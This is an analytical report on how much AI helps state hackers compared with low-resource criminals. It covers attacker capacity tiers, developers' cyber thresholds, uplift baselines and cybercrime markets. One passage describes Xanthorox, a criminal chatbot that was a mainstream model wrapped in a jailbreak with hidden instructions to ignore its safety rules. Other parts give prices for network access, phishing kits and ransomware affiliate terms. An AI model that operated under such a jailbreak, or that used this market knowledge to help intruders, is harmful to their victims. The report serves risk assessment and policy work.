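# Assessing how much AI helps state hackers compared with low-resource criminals

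## What uplift means and which attackers are being compared

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than without it. A teenager who uses a chatbot to produce their first working attack has received uplift. So has an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search a stolen email archive overnight, a job that would have taken ten analysts weeks. The same model is unlikely to help both attackers equally, and much of the disagreement about AI and cyberattacks is about which of them it helps more.

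AI developers need to know how much AI helps each kind of attacker because they have to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Governments need to know because a rise in petty extortion and a stronger foreign spy service call for different responses. For companies that run networks, defence gets much more expensive as the expected attacker gets better. Many of these companies rely, knowingly or not, on what Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security tasks, calls attacker scarcity in *Offense at Scale*. Irregular gives the example of a 50-person software firm, which expert intruders leave alone mainly because they have more valuable targets. If AI made expert work cheap, the firm would lose that protection.

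### How an intrusion works

Most intrusions follow roughly the same order. The attacker first finds out who works at the target, which of its machines face the internet and what software they run. The attacker then gains a first foothold (initial access), which may take a stolen password, a deceptive email or a flaw in exposed software. The foothold is usually a machine with limited access, such as an ordinary employee's laptop, so the attacker tries to gain an administrator's privileges and then moves to other machines in the same network (lateral movement). Throughout, the attacker has to avoid detection and keep a way back in. Finally, the attacker carries out the purpose of the intrusion, such as copying files, encrypting them for ransom or breaking equipment. A criminal still has to turn the result into money.

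Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), advises AI developers to go through the chain step by step and look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) Suppose an operation has six steps, and the attacker gets through five of them nine times in ten but through the remaining one only one time in twenty. The whole operation then has about a 3% chance of success. If a model made success certain at one of the five easier steps, that chance would rise to 3.3%. If it instead raised the odds at the hardest step to one in two, the chance would rise to about 30%. This calculation ignores retries, which are common in real attacks, but help still matters most at the step where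 the attacker would otherwise have failed.

Irregular concludes from this that early evaluations missed progress on single steps, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, because they tested whether a model could carry out a whole intrusion alone. It argues that a model that speeds up those steps changes the economics of an attack even if a human directs it throughout. The argument seems right within limits, but Irregular sells this kind of testing, and different attackers are weak at different steps.

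A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker in. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that some systems have not yet patched. Attackers using an N-day start from a public description, often with sample code, and succeed against organisations that update slowly. An attacker must find or buy a zero-day, but can use it on a target that has installed every update. The research organisation RAND further separates patched flaws on machines that nobody has updated from reported flaws that the maker has not fully fixed, and attackers who find individual zero-days from those who have direct access to them at scale. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about who has direct access at scale.

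According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, had helped to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of these, 588 were previously unknown and 360 were already known. These are a developer's claims about its own product. A kernel exploit also usually serves just one stage of an intrusion, the step from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's.

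Attackers can use AI as a chatbot or as an agent. A chatbot answers in text, so someone has to copy the suggested command, run it, work out why it failed and ask again. A novice who cannot understand the error message gets stuck. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can run the command itself, read the output, change its plan and continue for many steps with little human input. The code and tools around the model are called scaffolding. An agent makes up for a novice's lack of understanding, while it mostly saves an expert's attention, since one person can supervise several operations at once. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fully autonomous system could work around the clock on many targets, whereas human operators have limited time.

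### The tiers of attackers

The most useful public scale for sorting attackers comes from a 2024 RAND study of how to protect the weights of AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The scale has five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions, which the table condenses. The figures are rough ceilings for a single operation. The illustrations in the last column do not come from RAND.

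| Level | Staff and skill | Time and budget | Typical of | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise and no existing infrastructure | Several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random | A student fires a downloaded exploit at random addresses |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person with some infrastructure of their own | Several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority work | A freelancer breaks into a regional retailer |
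| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals with major infrastructure; also insiders | Several months, $1 million | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A ransomware gang shuts down a hospital chain |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with vast infrastructure and state help such as legal cover | A year, $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | A spy service reads a foreign ministry's mail |
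| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years, $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Probably Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges |

The scale sorts operations rather than organisations, so a strong criminal group that sprays attacks at thousands of strangers is running an OC2 operation. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, so borderline cases do not undermine the scale.

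The budgets understate the gap between the strongest and weakest attackers because they cover a single operation and leave out what the attacker already owns. RAND points out that a state with existing tools and infrastructure can reuse them, so one more attack costs it far less than the full cost of developing the capability. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

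The gap between these attackers also involves more than hacking skill. RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and judged eight of them likely out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The full list includes bribery, wiretaps and physical break-ins, which a language model can help plan but for which it cannot supply the people or equipment. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated some methods as feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems and tricking employees. These methods rely on defenders' mistakes, so even a weak attacker without AI can do harm. That study concerns the theft of AI know-how, and its ratings may not carry over exactly to other targets, such as banks.

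Confidence in the scale is lower at its highest levels. RAND's experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Many of those with national security experience said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

In these terms, a low-resource criminal (an individual or small group with little money and limited skill, attacking mostly for profit) works at OC1 or OC2. An elite state operator, who can find new vulnerabilities and stay hidden in defended networks, works at OC4 or OC5. Mid-tier attackers, at roughly OC3 and perhaps the upper end of OC2, can run a multi-stage intrusion with known weaknesses and adapted tools, but cannot reliably defeat well-defended targets without being detected.

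### Why "state" and "criminal" are not enough

The labels "state" and "criminal" each combine who attackers work for, what they want and how skilled they are, but these often don't go together in the way the labels imply.

Some hackers work for the state as contractors. In February 2024 someone leaked the internal files of I-Soon, a private Chinese company that sold hacking services to the country's police and intelligence bodies. Its hackers were company employees, and the company had to win business. Other hackers work for the state and also steal for themselves. The security firm FireEye reported in 2019 that a group it called APT41 spied for China while also robbing video-game companies for its own profit.

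North Korea blurs the division in a different way, because the state itself steals for money, as criminals do, but with a government's staff and protection. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. RAND repeats an allegation that the regime spends 10% to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, around $400 million to $800 million, but the claim traces back to press coverage of a defector's warnings in 2015, so the figures deserve little weight.

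Some state programmes are weak. In 2018 the security firm Lookout and the Electronic Frontier Foundation traced a spying campaign to a building of Lebanon's General Security agency in Beirut. The operators relied mostly on deceptive messages and doctored apps, and needed no zero-days. In skill, they were closer to a competent criminal than to the agencies at OC5.

An assessment is therefore more useful if it records an attacker's capacity and purpose separately. Capacity is the best guide to how much a model could help, while purpose is a better guide to what the attacker will do with that help, and to whom. A finding that "state actors" gained little from a model is hard to use without knowing whether those states were of the Lebanese kind or the OC5 kind.

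### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than the same attacker would do without it. The improvement can be in at least four dimensions: success rate (the share of attempts that work), speed (how long an operation takes), scale (how many targets the attacker can handle at once), and depth. Depth covers how much of a network the attacker reaches, how well defended a target it can breach, and how long it goes undetected.

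A study that measures only one dimension can miss the gain entirely. When a team already breaks into nearly every target it chooses, a test of success rate will show almost no uplift, even if the team now needs only a week for what used to take three months.

Even within a single dimension, the choice of unit can reverse the ranking. In an invented example, a novice succeeds in 1% of attempts without AI and 10% with it, while an elite team goes from 90% to 95%. For the value row, suppose the novice's targets are worth $10,000 each and the elite team's $10 million.

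| Unit | Novice (1% to 10%) | Elite team (90% to 95%) | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of success rates | 10 times | 1.06 times | Novice |
| Percentage points | 9 | 5 | Novice |
| Reduction in failures | 9% | 50% | Elite team |
| Expected value per attempt | $900 | $500,000 | Elite team |

All of these units are valid. The ratio suits someone who wants to know whether a new class of people has become dangerous. The fall in failures matters to a defender who relies on stopping one attack in ten. Expected value comes closest to measuring harm. With gains of 9 points for the novice and 5 for the elite team, AI adds more expected value for the elite team if its targets are worth more than 1.8 times as much as the novice's. Counting the attackers and attempts at each tier could reverse that result, since there are many novices. A headline that AI "helps novices ten times more" may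 therefore be accurate without showing which group now does more damage.

Uplift differs between tiers because attackers differ in starting skill, bottlenecks, alternatives and access to models. A model can add only what the attacker lacks. Good exploit code does little for a crew whose main problem is staying hidden or laundering the proceeds. An attacker who could rent the same capability from other criminals, or who has a better tool in-house, gains little from the model. The strongest models may also be unavailable to an attacker, as with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to vetted customers.

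### Cyber thresholds in developers' frameworks

The question matters in practice because large AI developers have written it, more or less openly, into their safety frameworks. In these frameworks, developers name dangerous capabilities in advance and commit to safeguards once a model reaches them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can find zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and execute novel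 attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical cyber capability don't specify an attacker, whereas its biology levels in the same document specify whom the model helps. High concerns help for novices, and one route to Critical concerns help for experts. For cyber, the reader has to infer the tier from the harm OpenAI describes. At High, OpenAI worries about a larger volume of the attacks that already happen, which suggests the criminals and mid-tier groups who carry out most of them. At Critical, it describes catastrophe from "unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems. OC4 and OC5 actors have that capability today, and the fear is that a single actor of any tier could have it.

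OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, keeps almost the same wording for its middle cyber tier but specifies uplift "to small organizations". That suggests OC2 and OC3. It also sets a far lower bar for harm. The Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, harm that a criminal group could much more plausibly cause.

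OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a risk only if the outcome would be impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with older tools, and the company suggests using those of 2021 as the baseline. This test counts everything AI has added since then. Uplift, however, is measured against what the attacker would have done without the AI in question, which includes using last year's model. A new model can therefore meet OpenAI's test while adding little to what attackers already had.

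Google DeepMind instead bases its threshold on expected harm, whichever tier of attacker causes it. In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum published in February 2026, a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could reach this level by making a thousand criminals slightly more effective or one intelligence agency much more effective, provided the expected harm is large enough. Expected harm is arguably the right quantity to measure, but the definition doesn't include a method for estimating it.

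The Frontier Model Forum also lists the thresholds of its other members:

| Developer and level | What the model must make possible | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Discovery of new, high-value vulnerabilities and automated exploitation of them | Moderately skilled, with roughly undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | Much better or automated sophisticated destructive attacks, such as new zero-day chains or large, hard-to-detect intrusions | None |
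| Meta, Cyber 1 and 2 | Automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network; automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | None |
| Microsoft, High | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Low to medium skill |
| Microsoft, Critical | Exploitation of major vulnerabilities, or novel strategies against hardened targets | Low skill for the vulnerabilities; well-resourced experts for the strategies |

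The Forum draws two recurring concerns from these: help that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and systems that attack from start to finish without human involvement. It acknowledges that the frameworks generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers such as elite state operators (Microsoft's Critical level is an exception), although these attackers may be able to do the greatest harm. It suggests that they may get less immediate value from the tools and may pay more attention to international norms. It offers no measurements for either suggestion, and its report draws on discussions among the firms whose frameworks lack these thresholds. The Forum also leaves open whether a threshold should count many small gains across a population of novices or one large gain to a single attacker.

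OpenAI has begun to apply its upper level, Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in the then-unreleased model Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI still used the Critical threshold on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* made Astra the first model to receive that rating. GPT-6 Cyber received it in November.

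All of these ratings are OpenAI's judgements of its own models. They describe what a model can do "with the right tools and access", but don't cover who has those tools and that access. Second-hand accounts of the levels can also mislead. Irregular, for instance, describes High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The framework's definition of High mentions neither zero-days nor stealth, so a reader who relied on Irregular's description would picture a far more skilled attacker than the definition requires.

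## Setting the baseline: what attackers can already do without AI

An attacker who can rent a working phishing kit tonight gains little from a chatbot that could help write one by next week, so the formula for uplift has to include the alternatives:

> Uplift = success rate with the best option that includes AI − success rate with the best option that does not

Both terms include only the options available to this attacker, given their money, contacts and skill. An option may combine several tools, such as a model and a rented kit. If the difference is negative, a sensible attacker won't use the AI, so the uplift is zero. The same subtraction can measure uplift in speed, scale or depth.

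In an invented example, an amateur attacking small firms succeeds 2% of the time alone, 8% with a rented kit, 10% with AI and 20% with both. The uplift from AI depends on whether the amateur can get the kit and whether the kit and AI work together.

| The amateur's situation | Best without AI | Best with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot get a kit | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| Can afford the kit or the AI, but not both | 8% | 10% | 2 points |
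| Can have both | 8% | 20% | 12 points |

An assessor who compared AI with nothing would report an uplift of 8 points in all three situations. That is four times the correct figure for an amateur who would use AI instead of the kit, and a third too low for one who would use both. Using both gives an uplift of 12 points because AI helps with work that the kit leaves to its buyer. If AI only did the same work as the kit, using both would give a success rate of about 10%, and the uplift would stay near 2 points. So an assessor needs to know what attackers can buy and which parts of the job it covers.

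### Choosing a baseline

Much of the AI policy literature uses the term marginal risk for the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) by their marginal risk compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies had not clearly measured it. They also proposed considering existing defences, since a perfect phishing email adds nothing if the target's login system makes stolen passwords useless. They judged the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection, but the models of early 2024 were far weaker than today's.

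An assessor can choose among at least five baselines:

| Baseline | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Easy to test; shows everything the model contributes | Few real attackers work without help |
| Web search | Almost everyone has it | Leaves out paid tools and the AI that attackers already use |
| An older model | Isolates what one release adds | Small increases can add up unnoticed |
| An open-weight model | Its developer cannot take it back | Novices may be unable to run it; the baseline rises with every release |
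| Purchased services | Closest to what a criminal would really do | Quality is hard to observe, and some sellers deal only with people they trust |

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of human uplift typically use web search as the comparison, explicitly or implicitly. Search is convenient for an experiment, but it is a less realistic baseline for a criminal with $500 to spend than for a curious student.

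Whether the baseline should include older AI models is more disputed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they use. Suppose five successive models each raise a novice's success rate by 2 percentage points. Each increase looks harmless when compared with the previous model, but together they add 10 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern about shifting baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* considers shifting baselines especially dangerous when a developer compares an open-weight release with its own previous one, because nobody can withdraw either release.

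*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 at least six developers' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline. Microsoft's baseline included "currently available open-weights models". Meta's critical threshold applied only if the harmful scenario would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this test would clear a dangerous model if a rival had released an equally dangerous one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that if companies also count models they expect competitors to release, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

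A post-AI baseline is the right one for a company deciding whether a single release will change anything. Measuring how much AI as a whole has helped criminals or states needs a pre-AI baseline, such as OpenAI's suggested comparison with the tools of 2021. Assessors who give only one of the two figures should at least state which baseline they used.

The wording of a threshold can also leave out the alternatives that matter most. Amazon's framework sets its threshold at "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Amazon for not defining "material". "Publicly available" is also a problem, because it excludes a spy agency's private collection of exploits and, arguably, kits for rent on invitation-only forums.

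*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how an assessor might build a baseline for each tier. It breaks an attack scenario into parameters and estimates what each would be if attackers had no AI, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. These estimates get harder to make every year because recent incidents increasingly include attackers who used AI, while older ones predate changes in the criminal market unrelated to AI.

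*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares such baselines with estimates for attackers who have AI. With the AI of the time, expected risk had its largest relative increase in phishing by OC1 attackers, but it fell in the scenarios for OC5 espionage and for OC3 ransomware against large enterprises. AI shouldn't lower the risk from attackers who are free to ignore it, so either the estimates are noisy or they describe attackers who use AI when they would do better without it. Some of the estimates came from language models standing in for human experts, which is another reason for caution.

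### What a criminal can buy

Criminals divided up the work of an intrusion long before they had language models. GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, describes specialists who break into networks and sell the access, others who write malware and others who extract data. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* describes the "script kiddies", attackers with little knowledge who ran tools that other people had written. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Attackers can now buy help with almost every stage of an attack through a market called cybercrime-as-a-service.

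**Network access.** An initial access broker breaks into an organisation and sells the access, often as a working login for the organisation's remote-access system. Published prices look contradictory. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites figures from the firm Darkweb IQ that put the average price at about $1,400 in 2023 and $439 in 2026. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives an average of $113,275 across five forums in the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier.

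Most of the gap arises because Rapid7 recorded asking prices, which buyers may never have paid, and because one forum with extremely high prices raised the average. That forum was new to the sample, so the rise from the previous year doesn't show that access in general became more expensive. On RAMP, an invitation-only forum that ransomware crews use, the average was almost $6,400. Reasonable working figures are a few hundred dollars for cheap access and several thousand for access that a ransomware crew would find worthwhile. Cheap access fits within RAND's $1,000 budget for an OC1 operation, although Darkweb IQ describes much of it as "operationally constrained", meaning that buyers can't do much with it.

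Buyers get different levels of access. Of the privilege levels Rapid7 recorded, 43% were for an ordinary user of the company's network and 32% for an administrator of the whole network. Someone who buys an administrator's login has skipped one of the harder steps of the intrusion, so AI help with that step adds nothing for them. The trade is also becoming more important. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, reports figures from the investigation firm Mandiant in which prior compromise by another attacker accounted for 30% of the ways attackers got in, up from 15% a year before.

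In a ransomware affiliate programme, a core team supplies the tools and the brand, affiliates carry out the intrusions, and the two sides split the ransom (DarkOwl, *Ransomware Affiliate Programs*, 2026). Sophos' *Ransomware Groups Evolve Affiliate Models* reports that in 2025 one gang, DragonForce, advertised encryption and negotiation tools, storage for stolen files, a website for leaking them and technical support. Another gang, Anubis, offered affiliates 80% of the ransom for conventional ransomware, 60% for extortion with stolen data alone and 50% if they had already broken in and wanted help making the victim pay.

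Older ransomware programmes often charged affiliates to join. The Record gives fees of $500 to $1,200 for GandCrab and typically $1,200 to $1,800 for NetWalker, while the gang Qilin later let affiliates keep 85% of payments above $3 million. Flare's *The Ransomware Franchise Wars* describes a marketplace inside DragonForce's control panel where affiliates can buy access outright or take it on commission. An affiliate with a good reputation but no savings could therefore start an attack without paying for access or ransomware in advance.

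These offers are worth less than they appear because the sellers are criminals who may cheat their affiliates. Group-IB, a security company, describes programmes that withheld payments or disappeared with affiliates' money. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* reports that a Qilin affiliate left after a dispute over about $48,000 in unpaid commission and founded a rival gang, The Gentlemen, which listed 166 victims in the first quarter of 2026. An experienced affiliate can start their own operation if cheated, but a beginner has no reputation and little recourse.

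A phishing kit provides fake login pages, hosting and a panel that collects what victims type. LabHost, a phishing-kit service that police shut down in April 2024, charged an average of $249 a month, according to Europol. It could also capture one-time login codes, so customers didn't need to know how to get past that protection.

Stolen passwords mostly come from infostealers, malware that copies saved logins from an infected computer. Genesis Market, which police closed in 2023, sold data from individual infected machines for between $0.70 and several hundred dollars. The lower end of the market was therefore already cheap before capable AI agents existed.

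Once inside a network, criminals often use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that companies buy to test their own defences. A licence costs several thousand dollars a year, but pirated copies have circulated for years. In June 2024 an international police operation took down 593 internet addresses linked to illegal copies.

Ransomware affiliates who have bought access still have to move through the network, gain higher privileges, copy the data and deploy the ransomware, according to ZeroFox. They also have to avoid detection, choose a victim who can pay and launder the money. Even a successful intrusion often earns nothing. Only 28% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, according to figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported by The Record.

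AI that writes phishing emails or basic malware therefore competes with existing cheap products, as in the 2-point case of the example. AI that can navigate an unfamiliar network and recover from errors helps with work that buyers still do themselves, which is closer to the 12-point case. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025, against about $820 million to ransomware actors. Both figures are incomplete, but they suggest that buying access is a small part of the cost of a successful operation, so AI that made access free would reduce that cost only slightly.

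### What a state already has

States have more alternatives to AI than criminals do, but outsiders see fewer of them. The strongest agencies employ their own teams to find vulnerabilities and write exploits. Leaks occasionally reveal these teams' work, and other attackers have later used tools that got out of one state's hands. Contractors are easier to study than these in-house teams.

The 2024 leak from i-Soon shows what Chinese agencies could order from a supplier. The following year, the Justice Department (2025) charged 12 Chinese nationals, including i-Soon employees and two police officers. It alleges that i-Soon, which at times had over 100 employees, worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's state security and police ministries and billed them between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. These are allegations, but they give a price for a finished piece of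 espionage. If AI let a bureau read the same inbox for $1,000, the bureau would save money but gain no new ability. It would gain capability if AI opened inboxes that it could not previously afford or that i-Soon had failed to open.

i-Soon also sold products. BushidoToken (2024), in *Lessons from the iSOON Leaks*, a security blogger's analysis, lists software for extracting and analysing email and a platform that packaged public hacking tools as an automated service. An agency that now uses AI to search stolen mail should therefore be compared with one that already had mail-analysis software, rather than with analysts who read each message by hand. i-Soon also claimed to have an exploit that could take over a Twitter account after a single click, despite two-factor login.

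But sales documents are a poor measure of quality. The security firm HarfangLab judged i-Soon's tools for influencing social media "overblown". *An Online Dump Of Chinese Hacking Documents Offers A Rare Window*, a news report circulated by Maryland's intelligence-sharing centre (MCAC), said analysts considered the leak highly significant even though it revealed no especially novel or potent tools. The leak mattered more as evidence of an industry. Bernsen (2024), in *Same Same, but Different*, compared i-Soon with commercial spyware firms such as Israel's NSO Group, and the security firm SentinelOne, quoted by IT World Canada, described a competitive market of independent contractors. The Record reported that i-Soon also offered to train police officers to hack, so a police bureau could pay to learn hacking as well as to have it done.

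Large-scale automation also predates today's AI agents. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and the US military cyber unit CNMF, 2026) describes a contractor with ties to China's state security ministry. The contractor's QScan system distributed queued tasks to rented servers outside China, which scanned websites and tried to break into them. It had a library of more than 200 exploits and processed over two million scanning and penetration-testing tasks on one day in 2024. A separate network of hijacked devices hid where the traffic came from. In May 2024 the group scanned for a single known flaw and stole data from over 300 organisations.

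Comparing AI agents with a human typing commands would overstate AI's uplift, because QScan could already do much of the same work. The group's failures are a better place to look for uplift. In the agencies' sample timeline of 23 entries from 2018 to 2026, eight entries record scans that did not lead to access, on targets including the US Senate, a power company and an election system. An AI agent that could study such a target and find another way in might add something that a fixed library of exploits could not. But in September 2024 the group used zero-days against targets that included three US Department of Energy laboratories, so it had other ways to reach difficult targets.

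States can buy zero-days too. In 2024, Crowdfense, a broker that buys exploits from researchers and sells them to governments, publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for a set of flaws that would let an attacker take over an iPhone. A state may also obtain zero-days for less. The FBI and its partners say that, as of September 2021, a Chinese government testing centre passed vulnerabilities to the state security ministry before publishing them. QTFY's members traded exploits and access to victims' networks among freelancers.

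A government without such networks can buy a complete product. In an offer leaked in 2022, the spyware vendor Intellexa asked €8 million for a system that could spy on ten phones at a time. That is within RAND's $10 million budget for an OC4 operation, so even a state with few skilled hackers may have a strong baseline against phones. Its baseline against a well-defended corporate network could still be weak, and sanctions or a vendor's refusal could prevent the purchase. Assessors therefore need to know which vendors will sell to the state.

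Finally, states keep using tools they have already paid for. China-linked groups have used PlugX, a program for controlling infected computers, since at least 2008. Several of them later shared a more advanced program, ShadowPad. If an AI model writes a new tool like these, the state saves only the cost of writing or updating one itself. A state whose old tools have become easy to detect gains more because it needs replacements.

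### AI inside the criminal market

Comparing one attacker with and without AI misses AI's effect on the tools that attackers buy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a skilled developer uses AI to improve the kit from the earlier example, raising its buyers' success rate from 8% to 11%. If 1,000 buyers each make one attempt, there are 30 more victims, even though none of the buyers used AI themselves.

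An experiment on those buyers could make AI look less dangerous, because both groups would start with the improved kit. If success with the kit and a chatbot stayed at 20%, the measured uplift would drop from 12 points to 9, since part of AI's contribution would be counted in the baseline. Researchers running trials with human participants can't detect this unless they know how the tools were developed.

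There is some evidence that sellers benefit, but not enough to measure the effect. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* claims that AI agents created a large oversupply of tools for breaking in, which drove down the price of access. Flashpoint sells threat intelligence, so it has an interest in a dramatic explanation. Millares (2026), in *Flashpoint*, gives the company's figures for the fall, from $1,427 to $439, which are so close to Darkweb IQ's that the two sets may share a source. The fall seems plausible, but its cause is uncertain. Chainalysis attributes it to both AI and the logs that infostealers produce, and a drop in ransom payments could also have reduced what buyers would pay.

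Sellers can spread AI's mistakes as well as its benefits. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes two ransomware variants, FunkLocker and RALord, that share encryption flaws specific to templates from WormGPT, a criminal chatbot. Such flaws may let defenders recover files without paying, and an inexperienced affiliate is unlikely to notice them. CSIS also describes VoidLink, a sophisticated malware framework whose capable developer relied mostly on AI, but considers it an outlier.

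Some sellers offer the AI itself. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, written for the security company Trend Micro, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested one of the best-known products. Xanthorox cost $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for an advanced package, and its developer advertised it openly with a website and video tutorials. The seller claimed to run custom-built models on private servers. In the test, Xanthorox wrote a working program for launching hidden code on Windows and a tool for disguising scripts, both with clear instructions. It could not reach the internet or the dark web, and it had no information about reasonably recent vulnerabilities.

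The researchers also found hidden instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules, which a model built without such rules should not need. When they asked the chatbot what it ran on, it named Google's Gemini Pro. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, but Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing Google's models in violation of the company's rules. The product was, at least in part, a mainstream model with a jailbreak (instructions that defeat its safeguards) and a dark persona.

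Against a baseline of no AI, a subscriber gains whatever help the underlying model provides, but against a baseline of someone who can jailbreak the same model, the gain is mainly convenience and a promise of privacy that nobody can verify. The $300 monthly fee could instead cover a good part of the price of an average network foothold, by Darkweb IQ's figure. Sancho and colleagues did not test Agentex, a version that turns a request for ransomware into a finished program and may be more useful to a novice who cannot compile code. They also tested what they believed to be an early Gemini model, so their results don't show the limit of what a similar service could do with a current one.

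Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a similar picture across the wider market. Most products are jailbreaks, interfaces to commercial models or adapted open-weight models. FraudGPT appeared in mid-2023 at a few hundred dollars a month and mainly helps with scams and phishing pages. The creator of the original WormGPT closed it in August 2023, but other sellers reuse the name for products that share none of its code and often run on mainstream models such as Grok or Mixtral. Simple services start at a few dozen dollars, professional ones can cost thousands, and some are frauds. Rapid7 adds that free tools and stolen accounts for legitimate AI services remain the default at the cheap end of the market.

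Trend Micro nonetheless claims in its later survey, *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, that "the barrier to entry has collapsed". But cheap kits had already lowered that barrier a long way for phishing and simple fraud. The security firm ReliaQuest found that attackers treat AI as something to buy and fit into existing workflows, and that their basic methods have not changed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*. If that is right, the most realistic baseline for measuring how much AI helps criminals is a criminal who already has these kits, stolen passwords and rented ransomware.

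## Establishing which models each attacker can use

In the formula for uplift, "the best option that includes AI" means the best model the attacker can use, with whatever safeguards it has when they use it. The amateur in the earlier example succeeds 2% of the time alone and 10% with AI. If the 10% comes from a laboratory test of a model the amateur cannot get, and the best model they can get would raise their success rate to 5%, the uplift is 3 percentage points instead of 8.

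Published tests often measure a model in a form that few attackers can use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article about an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reports that the most capable proprietary models averaged 20 cases of arbitrary code execution (running code of the attacker's choice) with their safeguards off, but a customer with an ordinary account gets those models with the safeguards on. Tests of open-weight models can understate what an attacker could do with them, because an attacker who downloads a model can remove its refusals and adapt it. So for each kind of access, an assessor has to ask which tiers of attacker can use it, what it costs them and who can see them using it.

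### Public services with safeguards

Almost anyone with a payment card can rent the main commercial models, and the price excludes very few attackers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. RAND's $1,000 budget for an OC1 operation would cover eleven such attacks.

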